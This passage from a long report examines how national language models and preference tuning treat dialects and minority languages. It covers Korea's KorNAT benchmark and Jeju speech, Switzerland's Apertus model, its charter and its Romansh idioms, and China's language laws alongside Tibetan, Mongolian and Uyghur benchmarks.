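Lee and colleagues tested seven models, all from 2023 or shortly after. The last column gives the share of school questions each answered correctly.

| Model | Three-option score | Neutral-adjusted score | School knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 0.626 | 0.625 | 100% |
| PaLM-2 (Google) | 0.532 | 0.302 | 66.4% |
| Gemini Pro (Google) | 0.513 | 0.312 | 63.9% |
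| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 0.448 | 0.300 | 38.6% |
| GPT-3.5 (OpenAI) | 0.435 | 0.315 | 32.0% |
| Claude-1 (Anthropic) | 0.407 | 0.321 | 33.5% |
| HyperCLOVA X (Naver, Korea) | 0.318 | 0.414 | 70.7% |
| Llama-2 (Meta) | 0.315 | 0.370 | 32.2% |
| Always "neutral" | 0.190 | 0.388 | |

HyperCLOVA X, which the Korean company Naver trained on a large Korean collection, knew the most about Korea. On values it came second to last by one score and first by the other, because it tended to stay neutral where opinion was divided. Whether it is the most Korean of these models or one of the least depends on whether a good model should take a side. The survey can't answer that, since it asked people what they thought about the issues and not what they wanted a chatbot to say about them. (The researchers also used a newer version of HyperCLOVA X for the knowledge questions than for the values.)

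Asking GPT-3.5 how someone from Korea would respond raised its three-option score from 0.435 to 0.503. Asking how an American would respond raised it almost as much, to 0.486, so most of the gain probably came from making the model more likely to take a side. GPT-4's score rose to 0.528 with the Korean prompt but hardly changed with the American one, which suggests that its gain came more from knowledge of Korean opinion.

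In a final check, people saw PaLM-2's and Llama-2's answers to 100 of the questions, with reasons for each answer, and picked the one closer to their own view. A majority preferred PaLM-2's answer on 94 of the questions. The three-option score seems to track what most people like, but the check doesn't measure how well either model served everyone else.

### What happens to minorities in the survey

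Sixty-two of the respondents lived in Jeju, so a typical question had about two answers from the island. After weighting, Jeju counts for about 1.3 percent of the national result. If the rest of the country supported a policy by 60 to 40 and everybody in Jeju opposed it, the national figure would still be 59 percent in favour, and a model would get the higher score for supporting it. That figure would accurately reflect national opinion, but it is a poor guide to how a model should talk with Jeju residents about the island's airport or its tourists.

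Lee and colleagues measured how far apart answers were by sex and age group, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The average distance was 0.11 between men and women, which they considered minimal, and 0.19 between people in their twenties and those over sixty. With so few answers per question, chance alone would produce roughly 0.09 between the sexes and 0.14 between two age groups, so the real differences are probably smaller than those measured. The models' scores also varied little by age and sex.

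However, averages over 4,000 questions can hide disagreement on the few that matter most to a group. Only 39 respondents identified as LGBTQ+, so the other 99 percent would determine the best answer to a question about LGBTQ+ rights.

The tables of participants cover religion, disability and jobs but not politics, even though many of the questions concern the president's policies. Weighting by region makes the sample a little more politically balanced, because Jeolla in the south-west votes overwhelmingly for the liberals and much of Gyeongsang in the south-east votes for the conservatives. It can't correct for a survey panel that leans one way within each region. It also doesn't help the smaller side on any question, because answers that match the larger side still score higher.

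Lee and colleagues had good reasons to build the benchmark. Most earlier tests of values came from Western countries, and an acceptable answer in one culture can be offensive in another. Surveying the public was also more democratic than letting a few AI researchers decide what Koreans believe. They kept the full spread of answers because a single majority label throws away information, but scoring one answer at a time loses much of it again.

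A fairer test would ask a model the same question many times, or ask it to estimate how survey respondents split, and compare the result with the survey. It could also give credit for explaining both sides, which a multiple-choice test can't do. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that models may answer differently when they write freely. A survey could instead ask people what principles a model should follow, as the Swiss developers of Apertus did.

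The opinions also go out of date. The questions come from Korean news between August 2022 and July 2023, and Lee and colleagues say the data will need regular updates. They planned a public leaderboard for June 2024 and a full release of the data for December 2024.

### How four raters out of five can decide almost every reply

KorNAT only tests models. Preference tuning changes them, and it can push a model towards the majority in much the same way.

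If 80 percent of raters prefer a reply in standard Korean to the same reply in dialect, a reward model trained on their pooled choices scores the standard reply higher by ln(0.8 / 0.2) ≈ 1.39.

Tuning looks for the probabilities π(y) of each reply y that make the following as large as possible, where π₀(y) is the reply's probability before tuning:

average of r(y) − β × average of ln(π(y) / π₀(y))

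The first part is the average score, and the second is the penalty for moving away from the original model. At the optimum, r(y) − β ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) is the same for every reply, since otherwise the model could gain by making one reply a little likelier and another a little less likely. Comparing the two replies gives

final odds = starting odds × exp(1.39 / β) = starting odds × 4^(1/β)

The table shows how often a model that starts at 50/50 would end up using the dialect. The last column is for a majority of 60 percent instead of 80 percent.

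| β | Odds of standard to dialect, 80/20 raters | Dialect replies, 80/20 raters | Dialect replies, 60/40 raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 to 1 | 20% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 16 to 1 | 5.9% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 256 to 1 | 0.4% | 16% |
| 0.1 | about a million to 1 | 0.0001% | 1.7% |

Only the first row matches the raters, and only because the model started at 50/50. If dialect initially made up 20 percent of the model's replies, exactly the raters' proportion, the starting odds would be 4 to 1 against dialect. Tuning with β = 1 would make them 16 to 1, reducing dialect to 5.9 percent of replies. A dialect that is rare in the training text is therefore rare in the model's replies after pretraining, and tuning makes it rarer.

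This simplified result assumes that the two replies differ only in variety, that the reward model fits the pooled choices perfectly, and that training reaches the optimum. β depends on the scale of the scores, so developers who rescale them can't compare their β directly with the table.

The most important assumption is that the score does not depend on who is asking. A reward model takes both the question and the reply as input, so if people in Jeju rated answers to questions written in Jeju's own speech, the model could learn that dialect replies are better for those questions. It has little chance to learn this when raters are pooled and most questions are in standard Korean.

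*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) makes the argument more generally. It offers a proof that tuning with a single reward can't align a model with groups whose preferences differ, and says the resulting model follows the majority while "completely ignoring" the minority. That wording fits the bottom of the table better than the top, because a strong enough penalty lets a minority keep some of the replies, though seldom a share that anyone chose.

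### Separate rewards, or a model that notices who is asking

*MaxMin-RLHF* proposes learning a separate reward for each group, then tuning the model to raise the score of whichever group is worst off. This protects a minority from being outvoted, but it can be a poor compromise when the groups want incompatible things.

Suppose 80 percent of users speak the standard variety and 20 percent speak another. Users are happy only with replies in their own variety, and the model can't tell which one they speak. If it always writes the standard, it satisfies the whole majority and none of the minority. The fairest policy by the max-min rule is to use each variety half the time. Every user then gets the wrong variety half the time, so only 50 percent of users are satisfied on average.

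A model that could tell which variety a user wanted would satisfy everybody. The user's own writing often shows this, and where it doesn't, the user can choose a variety in the settings. The preference pairs that Kou and colleagues designed for African American English and Singlish work this way, favouring dialect only in replies to people who use it. For a default voice, adapting to the user seems clearly better than a compromise between groups. Users still need a way to opt out, because someone may write to a chatbot in dialect but want it to write a job application in the standard variety.

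Values are harder, because a model that guessed from a user's dialect that she came from Jeolla, and then gave her the political opinions common there, would both stereotype and flatter her. She would also lose the chance to learn what other people think. On divided political questions, it is better to describe the disagreement to everyone, so HyperCLOVA X's frequent neutrality seems more sensible than its three-option score would indicate.

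Someone also has to decide what counts as a group. If Jeju is one, the max-min rule protects its roughly 700,000 people as much as the nine million in Seoul. If all dialect speakers form one group, Jeju is a small minority within it, and others' preferences can again outweigh its own. Developers can instead use a program to group raters by their choices, but it can't identify a group with hardly any raters.

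### Can models write Korean dialects?

Mainland dialects differ from standard Korean mainly in intonation, endings and some vocabulary, and people from Seoul can follow most of what they hear. Jeju's speech is different enough that many linguists consider it a separate language. Shopkeepers there may welcome customers with *honjeo opseoye*, while those in Seoul would say *eoseo oseyo*. UNESCO classified Jeju's speech as critically endangered in 2010, and most of its fluent speakers are old.

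*Steering LLMs toward Korean Local Speech* (2025) tested five models on translation into the dialects of Jeolla, Gyeongsang and Jeju, with 300 sentence pairs for each dialect. Three of the models, HyperCLOVA X, LG's EXAONE and EEVE, specialize in Korean. The researchers had each model translate directly, then gave it examples and made it revise its attempts. Higher scores in the table mean output closer to the dialect.

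| Model | Direct translation | With examples and revision |
|---|---|---|
| HyperCLOVA X | −0.37 | −0.06 |
| EXAONE 3.5 | −0.39 | 0.27 |
| EEVE | −0.38 | −0.05 |
| Llama 3.1 (Meta) | −0.37 | −0.10 |
| Gemini 1.5 (Google) | 0.36 | 0.39 |

The three Korean models did no better than Llama in direct translation despite specialising in Korean, and Google's Gemini did far better than all four. This suggests that a model can do well on questions about Korean history and literature, as HyperCLOVA X did in KorNAT, and still write almost entirely in standard Korean. It doesn't show that Korean training is useless for dialects, because Gemini was probably much larger. EXAONE improved a great deal with help, so it had evidently learned some dialect that it didn't use at first.

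The scores depend on a program that compares the meaning and form of sentences, and the researchers had to train it on dialect first. Without that training, it gave every model a score of about zero, whether or not the model had written dialect. A ministry that evaluated its models with ordinary tools could easily miss the problem.

These are also averages over three dialects. Jeju's speech is much further from the standard than the others, so a decent average doesn't guarantee that anyone in Jeju would recognise the result. The models were also translating on request, so the test measures their ability to write dialect and doesn't show how they would reply to a message from Jeju.

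Enough material exists for better tests. *Metric-Construction Coupling Inflates Measured Synthetic Dialect Recovery* (2026) cites collections of recorded speech from Gangwon, Gyeongsang, Jeolla, Jeju and Chungcheong, which cover every region outside the capital area. It also cites a separate collection from middle-aged and elderly dialect speakers, who are the most likely to need help in dialect from a public service.

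In August 2025 the science ministry chose five teams, including Naver and LG, to build home-grown foundation models, the large general models on which other services run. The teams compete for continued support through successive evaluations, which gives them a strong reason to work on whatever is measured. If dialects don't affect the results, a team gains no advantage by collecting Jeju speech. The state could change that at little cost by adding a few hundred questions in each regional dialect, with separate scores for understanding the dialect and replying in it. This would also be one way to carry out its legal duty to preserve dialects.

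## Switzerland: a charter of national values and the varieties it leaves open

The builders of Apertus, the Swiss national model, wrote eleven principles for chatbots and asked residents of Switzerland whether a chatbot should follow them. Almost everyone said yes, but none of the principles specifies which variety of German or Romansh the model should write. During preference tuning, models made abroad produced the scores. In South Korea, researchers instead surveyed people's opinions and scored each model by how many people agreed with it.

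### Dialect for everyone, Romansh in five idioms

Switzerland's constitution names German, French, Italian and Romansh as the national languages. About six in ten residents have German as their main language. Most of them speak a Swiss German dialect and write standard German, one of Ferguson's four main cases of diglossia. The dialects carry no stigma. Bankers and cabinet ministers speak them as readily as farmers do, and in 2011 voters in the canton of Zurich chose dialect as the language of kindergartens.

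Swiss Standard German differs a little from Germany's. "I don't know" is *Ich weiß nicht* in Berlin and *Ich weiss nicht* in a Swiss newspaper, because the Swiss don't use the letter ß. Someone from Zurich would say *Ich weiss nöd*, and someone from Bern *I weiss nid*. The dialects have no official spelling, but people constantly write them in messages to friends.

French and Italian speakers learn standard German at school and often can't follow dialect. German-speaking members of the federal parliament therefore switch to the standard in debates. More dialect in Swiss public life would make things easier for the largest language group and harder for two smaller ones, the reverse of the usual situation.

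Romansh has about 60,000 speakers, in the eastern canton of Graubünden. They write five regional forms, called idioms: Sursilvan, Sutsilvan, Surmiran, Puter and Vallader. "The fox was hungry once again" is *L'uolp era puspei inagada fomentada* in Sursilvan and *La vuolp d'eira darcheu üna jada fomantada* in Vallader. In 1982 the Zurich linguist Heinrich Schmid designed a common written form, Rumantsch Grischun, mainly by choosing whatever most of the larger idioms shared. The same sentence in Rumantsch Grischun is *La vulp era puspè ina giada fomentada*.

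Federal and cantonal offices adopted Rumantsch Grischun because few people wanted to pay for five versions of every law. In 2003 the canton decided to print new Romansh schoolbooks only in this common form, and about forty municipalities began teaching it. Many parents objected that their children would lose the idiom they spoke at home and learn a language that nobody had grown up with. In 2011 opponents founded the association Pro Idioms, municipalities began voting to return to their idioms, and the canton agreed to print schoolbooks in the idioms again. Official texts still use Rumantsch Grischun.

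### Swiss text that the Swiss model did not use

Two federal institutes of technology, ETH Zurich and EPFL in Lausanne, built the Apertus language model with the national supercomputing centre, CSCS, and released it in September 2025 in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. EPFL's launch statement, *Apertus*, named Swiss German and Romansh among the languages that other models had neglected. *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) reports 15 trillion tokens of training data in 1,811 languages, about 40 percent of it not in English.

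The text in smaller languages came from FineWeb-2, a web collection that Penedo and colleagues built. For German and 19 other large languages, the team used a quality filter that kept the best third of the pages and, towards the end of training, the best tenth. It didn't filter the smaller languages for quality, so pages labelled as Swiss German didn't go through the kind of filter that removed so much African American English. But if the language identifier mistook a Swiss German page for standard German, the filter would have ranked it against pages from German newspapers.

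To keep the languages in their natural proportions, the Swiss team also cut text in the smaller ones, keeping a random third of their pages and later a random tenth. This left out at least two thirds of the available Romansh pages at every stage. The National Library of Norway, by contrast, repeated its Nynorsk text ten times.

The team had also collected 6.8 billion tokens of Swiss material, mostly court decisions, along with parliamentary debates, Swiss web pages and about 213 million tokens of Romansh. It published this collection but didn't add it to the first version's pretraining, because it wanted that stage to be as neutral as possible. This is an odd choice for a national model, and the opposite of what Portugal did with its web archive. Without the Swiss material, language varieties keep whatever share they have on the web, so the model isn't neutral between them.

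Most of the deliberate work on Romansh came in supervised fine-tuning, which included 46,923 Romansh examples. About 29,000 were dictionary word lists to translate, and 16,322 were exercises in naming the idiom of a sentence. Only 1,506 were sentences to translate, and 139 were human-translated questions and answers. All 3,000 examples for Puter were exercises in naming the idiom, so this stage trained the model to recognise Puter but not to write it. Swiss German dialects had 6,179 examples in a mixture of about 4.2 million.

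### Better Romansh, unchanged Swiss German

The first Apertus could read Romansh much better than it could write it. Hernández-Cano and colleagues measured translation with BLEU, which counts the words and phrases that a translation shares with a human one. The better of the two Apertus models scored 37.3 from Sursilvan into German and 15.2 from German into Sursilvan. For Puter the scores were 33.7 and 9.9. Scores in two different languages aren't strictly comparable, but tests of Arabic dialects showed a similar gap.

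CSCS (2026) announced the next version, Apertus 1.5, on 24 July. In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) explain how they tried to improve the model's Romansh. They took genuine Romansh texts, used a program to identify the idiom of each, and translated them into German by machine. They then trained Apertus to turn the German back into the original Romansh. Any translation mistakes end up in the German, so the model learns to write Romansh from real texts. They used 5,000 examples for each idiom and for Rumantsch Grischun, less than one percent of the text examples in the fine-tuning mixture.

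The table shows how much Romansh text of each kind the team had collected for the first version, along with scores for translation from German. The scores measure how many short letter sequences a translation shares with a human one.

| Form of Romansh | Text collected, million tokens | Apertus 1.0 8B | Apertus 1.5 8B | Gemma 4 31B (Google) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rumantsch Grischun | 94.8 | 56.0 | 65.7 | 49.3 |
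| Sursilvan | 62.2 | 51.4 | 62.2 | 45.5 |
| Vallader | 28.9 | 47.7 | 60.1 | 39.5 |
| Surmiran | 15.5 | 46.2 | 62.1 | 40.6 |
| Puter | 6.2 | 44.9 | 54.9 | 41.6 |
| Sutsilvan | 5.9 | 42.6 | 53.5 | 38.6 |

The first version's scores follow the amount of text exactly, even though the model didn't train on this collection. The collection probably reflects how much people publish in each form, on the web and elsewhere. Rumantsch Grischun leads because the canton writes its laws in it. With the new examples, every score rose by about 10 to 16 points, and Surmiran caught up with Sursilvan. The model also had a lot of other training in between, but its scores in most other languages moved by only a point or two, so the Romansh examples very likely caused the gains.

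These scores give partial credit for Romansh in the wrong idiom, because the idioms share many letter sequences. Human ratings are more convincing. Bilingual raters from the team and its professional network compared translations without knowing which model had produced them. On a scale from 0 to 100, they gave the first Apertus 51.8 for Sursilvan and the new one 77.1. Two other European models, EuroLLM and Ministral, got 3.5 and 0.

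The same raters gave Apertus 1.5 only 34.2 for Bernese German and 28.3 for the dialect of St. Gallen, much the same as its predecessor's 35.0 and 25.0. The national model now handles Romansh, with 60,000 speakers, far better than dialects with about five million. The Romansh tests started from German and the dialect tests from English, but that can hardly explain a difference of more than forty points. Romansh has dictionaries, spelling rules and official texts in each idiom, which the team could use for training and checking. Swiss German has prestige but no written norm. The new version's fine-tuning mixture also had fewer Swiss German examples, 2,674 instead of 6,179.

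This may not matter much to the offices adopting Apertus. The Italian-speaking canton of Ticino is introducing a translation system based on the model, according to EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino*, and its civil servants need standard German. It matters more to someone in Bern who wants an answer in the language she texts in. Herzog (2025), in *Apertus*, reported that the first version was criticized for its mistakes and that experts thought it just needed time.

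All these translation requests named the form of Romansh they wanted, so they don't show which form the model uses when a pupil just asks for help "in Romansh". It would most likely use Rumantsch Grischun, which has the most text and the highest scores. If it does, pupils who use the model at school could again be reading the form that many municipalities voted out of their classrooms.

For German, the team did choose a default. In the system prompt it recommended for chatbots based on the first version, it instructed the model to use Swiss High German, without the ß. This separates the model's German from Germany's, much as AMÁLIA's default separates Portugal's Portuguese from Brazil's. In the same prompt, the team described the model as strong in Swiss German dialects, but the human ratings don't support this.

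### Who scored the answers

For preference tuning, the team took most of its prompts from a collection made for OLMo 2, an American model with no multilingual focus. Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, sorted them by whether people with different values would answer differently. Its labels matched those of volunteers who worked at the two institutes 73 percent of the time, and the volunteers agreed unanimously on only 52 percent of the items. After some additions from other collections, about one prompt in six was in the group where answers would differ with people's values.

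An existing reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, rather than a panel of Swiss raters, scored the answers to the 380,537 ordinary prompts. The Chinese developer Skywork built it on Meta's Llama and trained it on 26 million preference pairs that people and AI systems had selected together.

The team trained Apertus on relative rankings instead of the raw scores from Skywork's model. They first had Apertus write ten answers to each prompt, then gave every candidate answer a reward equal to the share of those ten that scored no higher. An answer that matched or beat seven of them got 0.7. This keeps the order of the answers but discards the size of the gaps between their scores. If Skywork's model consistently scored standard German slightly higher, that small difference could count as much as a large one.

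The team's β averaged about 0.03 after an adjustment for length, so moving up one place among the ten would in theory multiply an answer's odds by exp(0.1 / 0.03), or about 28.

The reward model also probably rarely had a dialect answer to score, and it couldn't favour a Bernese answer that no model had generated. Apart from Apertus itself, the candidate answers came from Llama and Qwen models, and most of the prompts came from a collection for an English-centred model.

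The team gave Qwen3-32B the full Swiss AI Charter and had it rate each answer to the 72,698 disputed prompts from 1 to 9. They told the model to reply with only a number, then averaged the possible ratings, weighting each by the probability the model assigned to it. An answer with a 60 percent probability of an 8 and a 40 percent probability of a 7 would get 7.6. Qwen then compared the five highest-rated answers in pairs.

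To check this method, the team had Qwen3-32B make good answers worse step by step and tested whether the ratings fell. The suggested ways to do this included typos and grammatical errors. A judge should notice those in standard German, but the team didn't check whether a judge that does well on this test might also mistake *Ich weiss nöd* for a misspelling of *Ich weiss nicht*.

Apertus 1.5 uses newer Qwen models for scoring. Its smaller version also has a separate charter stage, in which Qwen3.6-27B is given an answer and the charter and suggests improvements. Apertus then learns to produce, without the suggestions, the word probabilities it would produce with them in its input. The 8,354 prompts for this stage came from an English collection about safety.

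Xu and colleagues also measured how well the models followed the charter. The smaller model's score rose from 34.3 to 56.8 during general preference tuning, which didn't use the charter, and then to 66.7 after the charter stage. The larger model reached 72.2 without the charter stage. Much of the charter therefore seems to describe behaviour that general preference tuning rewards anyway.

### What the residents agreed to

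The charter's eleven articles cover topics such as accuracy, courtesy, preventing harm and keeping humans in control. The team recruited 163 residents through Prolific, an online service that pays people to take part in studies, and through a laboratory at ETH Zurich. Respondents read each article and rated how far chatbots should follow it on a five-point scale that ran, in effect, from always to never.

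Hernández-Cano and colleagues report average agreement of 97.3 percent, excluding neutral answers, but the rates they print for the eleven articles average 96.4 percent. With neutral answers included, about 91 percent of responses were favourable. Support was high by all of these measures, and even the least popular article, on not giving licensed professional advice, got 92.6 percent agreement.

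A chatbot's conduct is better based on the principles people think it should follow than on their own opinions about national issues, which the Korean survey asked for. But courtesy and sound reasoning are hard to oppose, and respondents could approve of everything without choosing between principles that conflict. Each article also combined several clauses, so someone who liked eight of the nine clauses on respectful communication but disliked the one on language had no way to say so.

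The survey had no comparison group either. If people in Germany or South Korea approved of the articles just as strongly, the result would show that the charter is widely acceptable, not that it is particularly Swiss. The rankings suggest the former. Respondents ranked verified facts and sound reasoning far ahead of everything else, and ranked the article on collective decision-making, which draws most directly on Swiss traditions of consensus and local control, relatively low.

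The published results have no breakdown by language region. A representative sample of 163 people would include about one Romansh speaker, too few for a reliable figure. It would include about fifty French and Italian speakers combined, enough to detect a large disagreement but not a small one.

### Whether the charter protects a minority's voice

Hernández-Cano and colleagues list multilingualism among the constitutional values behind the charter, but the word doesn't appear in its articles. Under the closest clause, responses should "respect linguistic diversity, accommodating different languages and communication practices when relevant". The clause doesn't mention dialects or Romansh idioms. A judge could take it as a reason to answer a Bernese message in Bernese, or decide that dialect wasn't relevant. Another clause calls for answers that the intended audience can easily understand,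 which could favour either choice.

A written principle could still help a group as small as the Romansh speakers more than pooled ratings do, because it applies however few they are. The charter is public, and the team plans to let outsiders help revise it, so Romansh organisations could propose that the model reply in the form the user wrote in, similar to Norway's rule for letters.

So far, the charter has had little chance to affect the model's voice. In the first version, Qwen applied it only to disputed prompts, but people are most likely to use dialect for everyday questions about buses or dinner. The instruction on Swiss High German is in the system prompt, not in the charter, and the large improvement in Romansh came from 30,000 translation examples.

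Training text and the system prompt probably explain more of Apertus's default voice than the charter or the imported scoring models do. Apertus had been trained on few examples of Swiss German before any scoring model rated its answers, and research on African American English suggests that preference tuning mostly strengthens an existing tendency.

Anyone could test this, because the team has published checkpoints of the smaller Apertus 1.5 from after each stage of tuning. Researchers could give each checkpoint a few hundred everyday questions in Bernese, Sursilvan, Vallader and Rumantsch Grischun, without asking for a particular variety, and have native speakers identify the variety of each reply. If replies in the user's variety became more common after the charter stage, the charter would be helping. If they became rarer during general preference tuning and didn't recover, the scoring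 models would be the more likely cause. If they were already rare after supervised fine-tuning, the main problem would lie in the earlier training.

A second experiment could test the judge directly by having Qwen rate the same answer to a Sursilvan question in Sursilvan, Rumantsch Grischun and German, once with the full charter and once without the clause on linguistic diversity. If removing the clause barely changed the ratings, the clause would need more specific wording to protect any idiom.

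## China: a common-language law and models for minority languages

Chinese law designates one common language, Putonghua, the form of Mandarin usually called standard Chinese in English. Two laws strengthened its position in 2026. Neither those laws nor China's rules on generative AI specify which language a chatbot should answer in. On tests in Tibetan, Mongolian and Uyghur, three of China's minority languages, an American model gets most of the best scores.

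### Putonghua, Chinese dialects and unrelated languages

The State Council, China's cabinet, settled the definition of Putonghua ("common speech") in February 1956. Putonghua is based on the northern dialects, with its pronunciation taken from Beijing and its grammar from model works in the modern written vernacular. Korea's standard language also takes its pronunciation from the capital, and Bembo likewise drew the grammar of his Italian from books.

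"He isn't at home now" is *tā xiànzài bú zài jiā* in Putonghua and *keoi5 ji4gaa1 m4 hai2 uk1kei2* in Cantonese (the numerals mark tones). Every word is different, and speakers of one can't follow the other without learning it. If mutual understanding were the only test, Cantonese and Wu (the speech of Shanghai and the area around it) would be separate languages. The Chinese government classes both as *fangyan*, literally the speech of a place, which translators usually render as "dialect".

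That choice is only partly political. Cantonese and Wu speakers learn the same written Chinese at school as everyone else, and many consider their speech a kind of Chinese. Pei, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Information Asymmetry Across Language Varieties*, note that Cantonese is arguably standardised, especially in Hong Kong, but that its speakers disagree widely about its status. The label also has legal consequences, because Chinese law promises each official ethnic group the freedom to use and develop its own language. Most Cantonese speakers belong to the Han majority, whose language is officially Chinese, so the law treats their speech as a dialect.

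Tibetan, Uyghur and Mongolian are separate languages, not dialects of Chinese. Tibetan is in the same family as Chinese, but the two are only distantly related, like English and Hindi. Uyghur is related to Turkish, and Mongolian belongs to a third family. Each of the three has its own script. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Diversity in Unity, Theory in Practice* that these three languages and Zhuang, a relative of Thai, appear next to Chinese on the country's banknotes.

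### What the laws require

The common-language law dates from 2000, and a revised version took effect on 1 January 2026. Wei (2025), in *Law on the Standard Spoken and Written Chinese Language (Revision)*, sets the old, draft and final texts side by side. Government offices must work in Putonghua and standard characters, and schools must use them as their basic language of teaching. The old law and the draft let other laws make exceptions for schools, but the final text dropped that clause. The revision also extended the rules for film and television to online programmes and games.

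The law requires the common language used in information technology products, and in public bodies' websites and apps, to meet national standards. This requirement applies to software's Putonghua and doesn't stop software from using other languages or dialects. In the areas it regulates, the law allows dialect when officials really need it for their work, in approved broadcasts, in arts such as opera and film, and where publishing, teaching or research requires it. It doesn't cover conversation at home or messages to friends, and it doesn't mention chatbots. A ministry would have good reason to make its chatbot answer in Putonghua, but the law doesn't clearly stop a company in Guangzhou from offering one that answers in Cantonese.

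The second law, on ethnic unity, passed on 12 March by 2,756 votes to three, according to JURIST's *China passes ‘ethnic unity’ law critics say threatens minority rights*, and took effect on 1 July. Wei's *Law on Promoting Ethnic Unity and Progress* (2026) gives the Chinese text and its drafts. Article 15 promotes Putonghua for preschool children, and pupils are expected to have a basic command of the common language by the end of compulsory education. Where a public notice needs both Chinese and a minority language, the Chinese must be more prominent. The second draft added the clause making Chinese the basic language of every school.

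The same article commits the state to respecting and safeguarding minority languages and promoting their standardisation and digitisation. A Tibetan language model would fit that aim, but the article sets no budget or deadline and gives nobody a right to a service in Tibetan. Article 31 supports using AI for exchanges between ethnic groups. It also bans content that spreads ethnic hatred or discrimination, and requires network operators to remove and report such posts.

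Generative AI has its own rules, the Interim Measures of July 2023, summarised in *Do Chinese models speak Chinese languages?* (Wang, Jo and Mimno, 2025). Providers must use lawfully obtained training data and take steps to improve its quality, accuracy and diversity. The output must uphold socialist values and avoid discrimination, and services that could influence public opinion need a security assessment. By January 2025, 302 services had completed the required government filing. The Measures don't explicitly mention minority languages or dialects. Since the content rules apply in any language, a company that offers Uyghur presumably has to check its Uyghur answers too. That may discourage some companies from offering it, but there seems to be no research on this.

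### Scores in Tibetan, Mongolian and Uyghur

*TLUE* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests language models in Tibetan, which about seven million people speak, using questions translated from Chinese benchmarks. In March 2025, most models did worse on it than random guessing. The best models have improved greatly since then, but the Chinese ones have mostly fallen behind.

In November 2026, Li and colleagues published CMiLBench, a set of 24,663 questions in Tibetan, Mongolian and Uyghur, and tested 14 models from China and abroad. The table gives their results for five models, all from late 2025. The exam questions come from the same Chinese collection that TLUE used, and guessing on them would score about 25. The translation scores measure overlap with a human translation and combine results to and from Chinese.

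| Model | Exams, Tibetan | Exams, Mongolian | Exams, Uyghur | Translation, Tibetan | Translation, Mongolian | Translation, Uyghur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash (Google) | 81.9 | 71.0 | 84.7 | 53.9 | 34.6 | 45.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 56.5 | 32.5 | 61.8 | 35.7 | 21.2 | 28.7 |
| GPT-5.1 (OpenAI) | 43.3 | 28.6 | 71.1 | 19.8 | 4.5 | 30.5 |
| Qwen3-Max (Alibaba) | 40.7 | 31.0 | 58.1 | 34.9 | 14.3 | 22.8 |
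| DeepSeek-V3.2 (DeepSeek) | 33.1 | 26.1 | 39.5 | 56.3 | 10.9 | 39.0 |

Gemini answered about twice as many Tibetan exam questions correctly as the best Chinese model. DeepSeek translated Tibetan best but did little better than guessing on the exams, so a model can apparently learn to translate a language without being able to reason in it. Foreign models don't always do well, since GPT-5.1 could barely handle Mongolian. The comparison makes little practical difference to people in Lhasa, because Google, OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their chatbots in mainland China.

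Models scored 11 to 14 points lower on questions drawn from the minorities' own history, folklore and medicine than on the translated ones. On the open questions about culture in Tibetan, Claude scored 48.2, Gemini 42.9, DeepSeek 29.6 and Qwen3-Max 14.8. But Claude and Gemini were also the judges, and a Gemini model had helped write the questions. The judges' scores correlated fairly well with those of human experts (0.77), so the ranking is plausible, but the exam and translation results are more trustworthy because they didn't need a judge.

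Mongolian was the hardest of the three languages. Mongolians in China write it in the traditional vertical script, while Mongolia mainly uses Cyrillic, so developers can't simply reuse Mongolia's much larger supply of text. Li and colleagues found that models did better in the languages with more text in two large web collections. Three languages are too few to establish a pattern, but the result matches those for Romansh and Nynorsk.

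Do Chinese companies give the languages of their own country any priority? Wang and colleagues compared six small Chinese models with four Western ones in 21 language varieties. One of their measures, information parity, compares how well a model predicts the same text in two languages:

information parity = total surprise at the English text / total surprise at the translation

A model would score 0.25 if the Tibetan version of a text were four times as surprising to it as the English one. The Chinese models scored higher than the Western ones in Mandarin and somewhat higher in Cantonese, but just as badly in the minority languages. Across all the languages, the two groups' average scores had a correlation of 0.93. The researchers also showed each model 101 texts in each of four minority languages and asked it to identify the language. Most models could recognise Tibetan and Mongolian but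 not Uyghur. Only Meta's Llama 3 was clearly good at recognising Uyghur.

Wang and colleagues suggest that developers everywhere work towards the same international benchmarks. Alibaba, for instance, tested its Qwen2.5 models in Turkish but not in Uyghur, a related language spoken in China. Their study used models that are now old and have seven to nine billion parameters, but CMiLBench found similar neglect in much larger ones.

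None of this measures a default voice. The instructions in CMiLBench were in standard Chinese, so it can't show whether a model answers in Tibetan when a Tibetan writes to it in Tibetan. Li and colleagues took its questions about values from a Chinese safety benchmark and translated them into the three languages. Those questions test whether a model keeps to that benchmark's standards in Tibetan, not whether it shares the views of Tibetans. Gemini scored 92.4 on them in Tibetan and Qwen3-Max scored 77.1, so the Chinese model had no advantage even here.

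### Models built for the minorities

Chinese universities have built smaller models for minority languages. Li and colleagues mention two early ones, CINO from 2022 and MiLMo from 2023, which were limited by their small size and lack of data. Researchers used such models for tasks like sorting articles by topic, not for conversation. Members of the team behind the Tibetan test have since built Sun-Shine, a conversational model for Tibetan culture based on Llama.

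Much of the work depends on public universities and state research grants. CMiLBench comes from Minzu University of China, a public university in Beijing that specialises in ethnic minorities. Its funders include the Chinese Academy of Engineering, the National Social Science Foundation and a data centre for Tibetan studies. Wang and colleagues nevertheless see no sign of official pressure on companies to spend money on minority languages. They cite growing demand for translation between these languages and Mandarin, for political, economic and cultural exchange. Such a translation system helps officials communicate with Tibetans, but it does not need to hold a conversation in Tibetan itself.

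The shortage of text affects what such models can learn. The MC² collection gathers web text in Tibetan, Uyghur, Kazakh and Mongolian from sources such as news sites. News sites within China are mostly state media, so a model trained on them would learn official prose much better than chat. CMiLBench also uses text scanned from printed material, including official language exams, and corrected by linguists. It leaves out Zhuang, the language of China's largest minority, because neither of the two big web collections contained any and good text was hard to find.

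Minority languages have minority dialects too. Tibetans in Lhasa, Kham and Amdo share a written language but speak very differently. The ethnic-unity law provides for standardising minority languages, which could make training text more consistent but could also lead to a model that requires Amdo speakers to adapt to another variety of Tibetan.

### Cantonese: good comprehension, little text

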